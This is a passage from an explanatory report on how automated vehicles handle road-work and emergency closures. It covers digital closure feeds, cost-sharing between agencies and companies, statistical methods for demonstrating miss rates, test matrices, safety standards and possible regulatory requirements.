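| Improvised | Help only if responders carry proper devices | Helps only after someone reports the problem |
| Placed without authority | Little effect | A missing entry is weak evidence, because many genuine closures have none |

Digital notice helps most with planned closures, whatever the condition of their devices. A faded drum is much less of a problem if the vehicle received notice of the closure five miles earlier. Digital notice doesn't help when a resident puts a chair over a pothole, because the resident won't register it as a lane closure.

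A work zone feed won't list a crash that has just happened, but someone may have called 911. Austin officials said the city automatically alerted all automated vehicle operators to every high-priority 911 emergency, and that the operators kept their vehicles at least 300 feet away for an hour. The alert can go out before the first firefighter arrives, and it works whether the crew then marks the scene with cones or a ladder.

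The distance suited the cars in Austin at the time, which drove at no more than 35 mph and could stop in about 150 feet. At 65 mph a vehicle needs about 440 feet, so a freeway service would need a larger zone. A fixed hour will also be too short for some incidents and too long for others. If the system was still running in March 2026, it didn't prevent a Waymo car from blocking an ambulance after the mass shooting in Austin.

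Cameras on other vehicles could find more of the unplanned closures. Blyncsy, which analyses dashcam images, had access to about 400,000 cameras when the National Academies team interviewed it in 2022. Its software searches for equipment such as barrels, cones and signs, so it would probably miss the chair too. A robotaxi fleet could do better by sharing the location whenever one car has to steer round an unexplained object.

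A more complete feed could make emergency closures more dangerous if developers misuse it. In the earlier example, a row of cones made a closure 4.8% likely. Suppose a feed lists 90% of all closures and almost never lists an open road as closed. Finding no entry would then cut the probability to about 0.5%, below the 1% threshold, and the vehicle would drive past the cones. But the missing 10% would include nearly every fresh crash, where the lack of an entry is no evidence that the road is open. A vehicle should therefore be more cautious when the feed lists a closure, but it shouldn't ignore cones it can detect just because the feed has no entry.

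### Who should adapt?

The best argument for public spending is that most of these measures help people too. An estimated 113,000 crashes and 850 deaths occurred at road works in the United States in 2024, according to the Volpe Center, and people must have been driving in nearly all of those crashes. Part 5 follows the same principle, that whatever keeps devices conspicuous for people will generally help machines. Agencies also know about planned closures before anyone else, so it would be wasteful for every company to rediscover them with its own cars.

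Some improvements are cheap. An interviewee told the National Academies team in 2021 that the connected features add a few hundred dollars to an arrow board, and a crew can convert an existing board in 60 to 75 minutes. Setting up a data feed costs more. FHWA's *Work Zone Mobility and Safety Program* records one-time federal grants in 2021 that averaged about $182,000 across 13 state projects. Someone then has to keep the data accurate, which the TRB committee says is difficult for agencies with few staff.

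The case against public spending is that companies chose to put these vehicles on existing roads and earn the fares. A small town that has trouble replacing its worn signs gains little from buying transmitters for a robotaxi company. Costs can also shift to the public without a formal decision. Austin began to require more cones and temporary signs where it would previously have used people to direct traffic, because it had heard that automated vehicles struggled with human directions. Texas law gave the city no power to regulate the companies, so it had to rely on good relations with them.

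Public spending also can't remove the need for vehicles to recognise closures unaided. Even if an accurate feed listed every planned closure in the country, crashes, floods and potholes would still cause unplanned ones that it didn't list. A company therefore has to build a vehicle that can handle a ladder across a lane without notice from a feed, and should pay for that itself.

Agencies could reasonably pay for what also helps human drivers, such as clean devices, prompt removal and accurate closure times. Companies should pay for equipment or coatings that only their vehicles need. They could also report the fallen signs and unlisted closures that their cars detect, which would help agencies correct the feeds and get the devices repaired.

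## How could anyone show that a system handles off-standard devices well enough?

Waymo's recall filings include a count of missed closures but no failure rate. A convincing demonstration would need a failure rate and would have to cover fallen signs and ladders as well as tidy rows of new cones.

### What to measure

An encounter begins when a vehicle approaches a place where something closes its path, or might appear to. It ends when the vehicle has passed, stopped or taken another route. The most useful measurements are:

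- missed closures, as a share of encounters in which the path was closed
- false closures, as a share of encounters in which it was open
- the distance at which the system first recognised a closure
- the vehicle's speed if it entered one

The two shares need separate denominators. Suppose a fleet encounters off-standard devices 10,000 times, 100 of them at real closures, and enters one closed lane. It has missed 1% of closures, but its operator could truthfully report one missed closure per 10,000 encounters.

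For recognition distance, the worst cases matter more than the average. Under the earlier assumptions, a vehicle travelling at 65 mph needs about 134 metres to stop, so a system that recognises closures at 200 metres on average is still dangerous if it recognises one in 100 at only 80 metres. Entry speed distinguishes a car that rolls slowly past the first cone and stops from one that drives through at full speed.

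Detection scores don't show whether a system handles off-standard devices well enough. Public perception contests rank systems by how closely their output matches labelled objects, according to *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (2023). But a system can miss one cone in a 13-cone taper and still stay out of the closed lane, or detect all 13 and drive between them.

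Crashes per mile don't help much either, because most miles contain no closure and a car can enter a closure without hitting anything. Serious crashes are also so rare that a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below one per 100 million miles. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) describes the mileage needed for claims of this kind as "prohibitively high".

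A car may not log a closure it fails to recognise, so a company should build its list of encounters from lane-closure permits, 911 records and roadside cameras, then check which of its vehicles passed those places.

### Thirty thousand closures without a mistake

If a system misses a share p of closures, and encounters are independent, the chance that it handles n closures without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For small p it is approximately

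p = 3 ÷ n.

To establish a bound of 1 in 10,000, the company therefore needs about 30,000 closures with no misses, about 47,000 with one miss, or about 63,000 with two. The system also has to be much better than the bound to pass reliably. A system that misses 1 in 100,000 has a 74% chance of getting through 30,000 closures without a miss, while one that misses 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance.

Testing ten kinds of device to the same bound takes 300,000 closures. Pooling them would reduce that number, but a pooled miss rate can be low even when the system handles one kind badly. Suppose one closure in 1,000 is improvised, and the system misses 5% of those but no others. Its overall miss rate is then 1 in 20,000, comfortably within the bound.

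Examples of rare kinds of closure also take a long time to collect. At four million miles a week, if Waymo's cars encountered one closure every 1,000 miles and one closure in 100 was improvised, they would encounter 40 improvised closures a week and take more than 14 years to reach 30,000.

Bayesian methods can reduce the amount of road testing needed by counting earlier evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that they could make road testing feasible if confidence in the vehicle is already fairly high. But the 2019 paper on road testing found that a conservative Bayesian method needed 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods in an example with 43 deaths. There is also little earlier evidence about improvised devices.

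### Fifty cars at one closure, and a new software version

The formula assumes that each encounter is independent. If 50 cars with the same software pass the same cones in one night and the first car succeeds, the other 49 are much more likely to succeed too. Failures are linked in the same way, as Waymo's clusters of entries in spring 2026 suggest.

A common approximation from survey statistics estimates the equivalent number of independent passes by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cars per closure and r is the correlation between their results. Suppose a company records 30,000 passes without a miss, with 50 cars passing each of 600 closures. If r is 0.5, the passes count as about 1,180 independent ones, and the bound on the miss rate is roughly 1 in 390 instead of 1 in 10,000. If the cars at each closure always succeed or fail together, the passes count as 600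 and the bound is 1 in 200.

It is hard to know in advance how strongly test results are correlated. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops a method for assessors who doubt that a vehicle's successive miles are independent. A simpler precaution is to count each road closure as one test, which is failed if any car entered the closure. Simulations need the same caution, because the results from a thousand versions of one taper may also be correlated.

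Software updates also weaken the evidence. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested. On a strict reading, the count restarts at zero with every release. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) instead treats a significant update, or a move to another country, as a change in the failure rate, and estimates the old and new rates together so that earlier results keep some weight.

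A company can run a new version of its software on recordings of old encounters. This quickly finds closures that the old version recognised and the new one doesn't. But engineers may have tuned the new version on those same recordings, so the company should keep some of them out of development.

### A sample test matrix

Combining the five kinds of departure from the standard with three lighting conditions, three speeds, a clear or blocked view, and the presence or absence of a conflicting cue gives 5 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 180 combinations. Estimating failure rates with 30,000 encounters for each combination would require 5.4 million encounters. Finding faults requires far fewer. Fifteen well-chosen layouts are enough to include every pair of conditions at least once, such as "improvised" with "night" or "65 mph" with "blocked view".

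A few cells might look like this:

| Device | Light and speed | View | Conflicting cue | Correct response | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn: drums with little reflective sheeting left | Night, 65 mph | Clear | Old lane lines run into the closed lane | Merge | Track |
| Missing: two cones gone from a straight row | Day, 65 mph | Truck ahead hides the next cone | The gap is wide enough for a car | Stay in the open lane | Simulation |
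| Left behind: fallen ROAD CLOSED sign | Dusk, 35 mph | Clear | Other cars pass and come out safely | Slow down, then continue | Road logs |
| Foreign: German panels and yellow lines | Day, 50 mph | Spray from a truck | White lines still visible | Follow the yellow lines | Road logs, then simulation |
| Improvised: ladder across the lane | Night, 35 mph | Bend hides it until 60 metres | Map and paint show an open lane | Stop before it | Track |
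| Improvised: chair over a pothole | Low sun, 25 mph | Parked van hides it until 30 metres | No other devices | Go round when safe | Track |
| Unauthorised: cone saving a parking space | Day, 25 mph | Clear | Traffic flows normally | Drive past | Road logs |

Simulation suits cases where the difficulty is in the layout or the traffic, because a developer can move a truck and remove different cones thousands of times. It is less reliable for reproducing how a worn drum reflects headlamps, and detectors trained only on WorkIng's simulated road works did badly on a real motorway. The developer should therefore run some layouts in simulation and on a track, and check that the results agree. The UN rules adopted in June 2026 require virtual testing tools to meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News.

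A closed track suits rare or dangerous situations because the team can use a real ladder and dummy firefighters, but time limits the number of runs. At ten minutes a run, 300 runs take 50 hours and can support a bound of 1 in 100, if the team varies the ladder, its angle and the site enough for the runs to count as separate trials. At the same pace, 30,000 runs would take 5,000 hours, more than two years of 40-hour weeks.

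Logged road data is the only one of the three that shows how often each situation occurs. It also contains oddities that no test designer would invent. But the road users in a recording can't react if the new software brakes where the old software kept going.

PennDOT's plan to leave live roads until last is sensible, because most faults should then come to light before any road worker is nearby.

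### Cones and drums on a Minnesota test track

*Influence of Autonomous and Partially Autonomous Vehicles on Minnesota Roads* (Espindola, Alexander and Rajamani, May 2023) describes physical tests that varied the spacing of devices. The University of Minnesota team ran the tests at the state's MnROAD test track, using a 2021 Chrysler Pacifica research minivan with automated steering and speed control.

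The team placed cones or drums on top of a painted lane line and drove past at about 5 mph. A commercial Mobileye camera system rated its own detection of the line from 0 (very poor or none) to 3 (very good):

| Spacing | Cones | Drums |
|---|---|---|
| 10 feet | 3 | 2 |
| 6 feet | 2 | 2 |
| 3 feet | 0 | 0 |

Cones just behind the line, where they didn't block the camera's view, made no difference.

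These numbers show only whether cones and drums hid the paint, because the camera's software wasn't set up to detect the devices themselves. The team also drove the minivan manually, according to the technical report, although the University of Minnesota's *Autonomous vehicles*, a news article about the project, says that it was in autonomous mode for the work zone tests. The results therefore contain no data on missed or false closures. The devices were also only 3 to 10 feet apart, much closer than in a normal freeway row, where cones may stand 130 feet apart.

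In a further test, Espindola and colleagues laid about 30 temporary raised markers down the middle of an unmarked road, and the camera system detected almost nothing. In another, they used painted freezer tape to make a line that diverted traffic into the opposite lane, but the system kept reporting the original lines instead. A car that steered by those lines alone would have driven straight on into the closed lane. They recommend that human drivers take over at highway work zones, which is reasonable for driver assistance but can't work for a robotaxi with no driver.

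The method, a baseline run followed by one change at a time, is worth copying. For an automated driving system, a tester would let the software drive, use realistic speeds and spacings, and record whether the vehicle entered the closed lane. Testing several vehicles would help too. SRF Consulting's *Steering the Future*, another Minnesota study at the same track, describes lane-keeping tests with four vehicles, including a Volvo truck whose cameras sat much higher.

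### What ISO 21448 and UL 4600 require

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work perfectly while the software fails to recognise what is in the picture. One of the standard's examples is a system that can't handle an uncommon road sign because the sign is missing from its specification.

In the standard, a triggering condition is a circumstance that sets off such a failure. The developer looks for these conditions, sets an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, and chooses a validation target, such as a number of hours without hazardous behaviour, to show that the system meets the criterion. The developer evaluates known and unknown scenarios separately. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* summarises the aim as proof that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently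 unlikely to encounter further unsafe ones.

A developer can estimate how often closures will involve kinds of device not yet in its logs. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If 10,000 logged closures include 40 kinds of device that appeared only once, about 0.4% of future closures will involve a new kind. To keep missed closures from new kinds alone to 1 in 10,000 or fewer, the system would have to handle at least 39 out of 40 of them correctly the first time. The estimate depends on how finely the developer divides devices into kinds, and closures missing from the logs will bias it.

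UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires a safety case. Its third edition (UL, 2023) provides long, explicitly non-exhaustive lists of things to consider. Situations in scope include a fire scene with hoses across the road, crowds in the street and failed traffic signals. Malicious physical acts are also in scope, so a developer can't leave out barricades set up as pranks.

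A developer may exclude some of these situations from the operational design domain instead of providing full service in them, but must then argue that the exclusion is safe. In one example, a developer that excludes unpaved roads without lane markings has to show that its vehicles can quickly identify paved roads that have lost their markings during repaving. By the same logic, a developer that excludes road works has to explain what happens when a vehicle meets unannounced road works.

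Neither standard defines how safe is safe enough. UL 4600 doesn't cover what level of risk society should accept, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that whoever writes the safety case has to define what "safe" means. UL 4600 also doesn't prescribe specific perception tests, although an early version required developers to report at least false negative and false positive rates, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021).

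### From the matrix to a safety case

Suppose a company wants to run robotaxis on city streets at up to 35 mph. Its main claim might be that the cars don't enter closed lanes at a speed that endangers people there. The matrix divides this claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence. For worn drums, the company could cite thousands of logged closures. For ladders, it could cite 300 varied track runs in which the car never entered the closed lane, and simulations that had correctly predicted some of those results.

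An empty cell is useful because it shows where the argument has no support. If nobody has tested a chain across an alley, the company can either test it or keep its cars out of alleys, but then it must show that they stay out.

The case also rests on assumptions that can turn out to be wrong. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators. These are fleet measurements used to keep checking whether the case still holds. Suppose the company claims a miss rate of at most 1 in 10,000 and then finds three misses in 5,000 independent closures. If the claim is true, the chance of a result at least that bad is no more than about 1.4%. The company should then restrict the service without waiting for a collision.

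### What a regulator could reasonably require

Current rules, including the UN's, mostly let manufacturers set the numerical criteria. According to UL Standards & Engagement, the proposed BUILD America 250 Act in the United States would require makers of automated trucks to present a safety case showing that their trucks are at least as safe as trucks without automation.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is more specific. Its original text, since amended, requires a system to respond appropriately to road works, crashes, obstacles and traffic signs. Test scenarios shouldn't be limited to values already seen in databases, and the approval authority may test any performance requirement itself. The regulation also suggests an overall criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation. A fleet would need to run for 30 million hours without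 a death to demonstrate that, and the result would still not show how well the fleet handles closures.

A regulator could go further without designing the vehicle:

- Companies report missed and false closures with the number of encounters behind them, separately for freeways and city streets.
- For common closures, including those with worn devices, they demonstrate a miss rate below 1 in 10,000. For each rare kind in the matrix, they demonstrate one below 1 in 100.
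- The authority runs some track layouts that the developer hasn't seen, with improvised devices among them.
- A vehicle that can't identify an object in its lane slows down enough to stop before reaching it.
- After a significant update, the company repeats a sample of the tests and releases the software to a few cars first.

These thresholds are a judgement. A fleet that met 4,000 closures a week and missed 1 in 10,000 would enter one every two and a half weeks. The limit is looser for rare kinds because they come up less often. If a kind is 100 times as rare, a miss rate of 1 in 100 produces no more missed closures than 1 in 10,000 does for a common kind. With three common kinds and seven rare ones, the looser limit reduces the total number of closures needed to demonstrate safety at these thresholds from 300,000 to 92,100. But firefighters at a fresh crash have less protection than a road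 crew behind a long taper. If missing a closure at a crash is ten times as harmful, the limit should be 1 in 1,000, which takes 3,000 encounters to demonstrate.

With a numerical limit, a company would also know when it had done enough. That is unclear in California's demand that Waymo prove it has corrected its freeway problem.

### The objections from cost and from human drivers

The track tests are feasible for a large company. Testing seven rare kinds 300 times each would take 350 hours, or about nine working weeks. For newcomers, encountering 30,000 common closures is a bigger obstacle. If 3,000 cars meet 4,000 closures a week, a company with 100 cars would meet about 133 a week and need more than four years to reach 30,000.

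The regulator could let the limit depend on fleet size. If a newcomer's 100 cars miss 1 closure in 333, they enter about as many closures in total as 3,000 cars that miss 1 in 10,000, and the newcomer could demonstrate the 1-in-333 rate in under eight weeks. But each of its cars would be more dangerous to the workers it passes, so the limit would have to tighten as the fleet grew.

The other objection is that people drive into closed lanes too. If human drivers miss 1 closure in 2,000, a limit of 1 in 10,000 is five times as strict, and it could keep automated vehicles off the road even if they crash less often than human drivers overall. The UN rules use a competent human driver as the standard, and the European regulation refers to competently and carefully driven vehicles, but a regulator can't apply either comparison to closures without knowing how often such drivers miss them.

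Roadside cameras could provide much of the evidence. They would record every human-driven or automated vehicle that passed a sample of closures, and the speed of any that entered. Analysts would have to exclude works vehicles, and they often couldn't tell a mistake from a deliberate short cut. The sample would also have to be large. If human drivers entered closures 20 times in 100,000 passes and automated cars 10 times in 100,000, the difference could still be due to chance.

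Even if robotaxis and human drivers missed closures at the same average rate, the risks would differ, because cars that share software can repeat the same mistake at the same closure. A robotaxi's good record elsewhere doesn't protect the people on foot there. A careful human driver's miss rate is therefore a sensible minimum standard, but operators should also have to keep the rest of the fleet away as soon as one car enters a closure.
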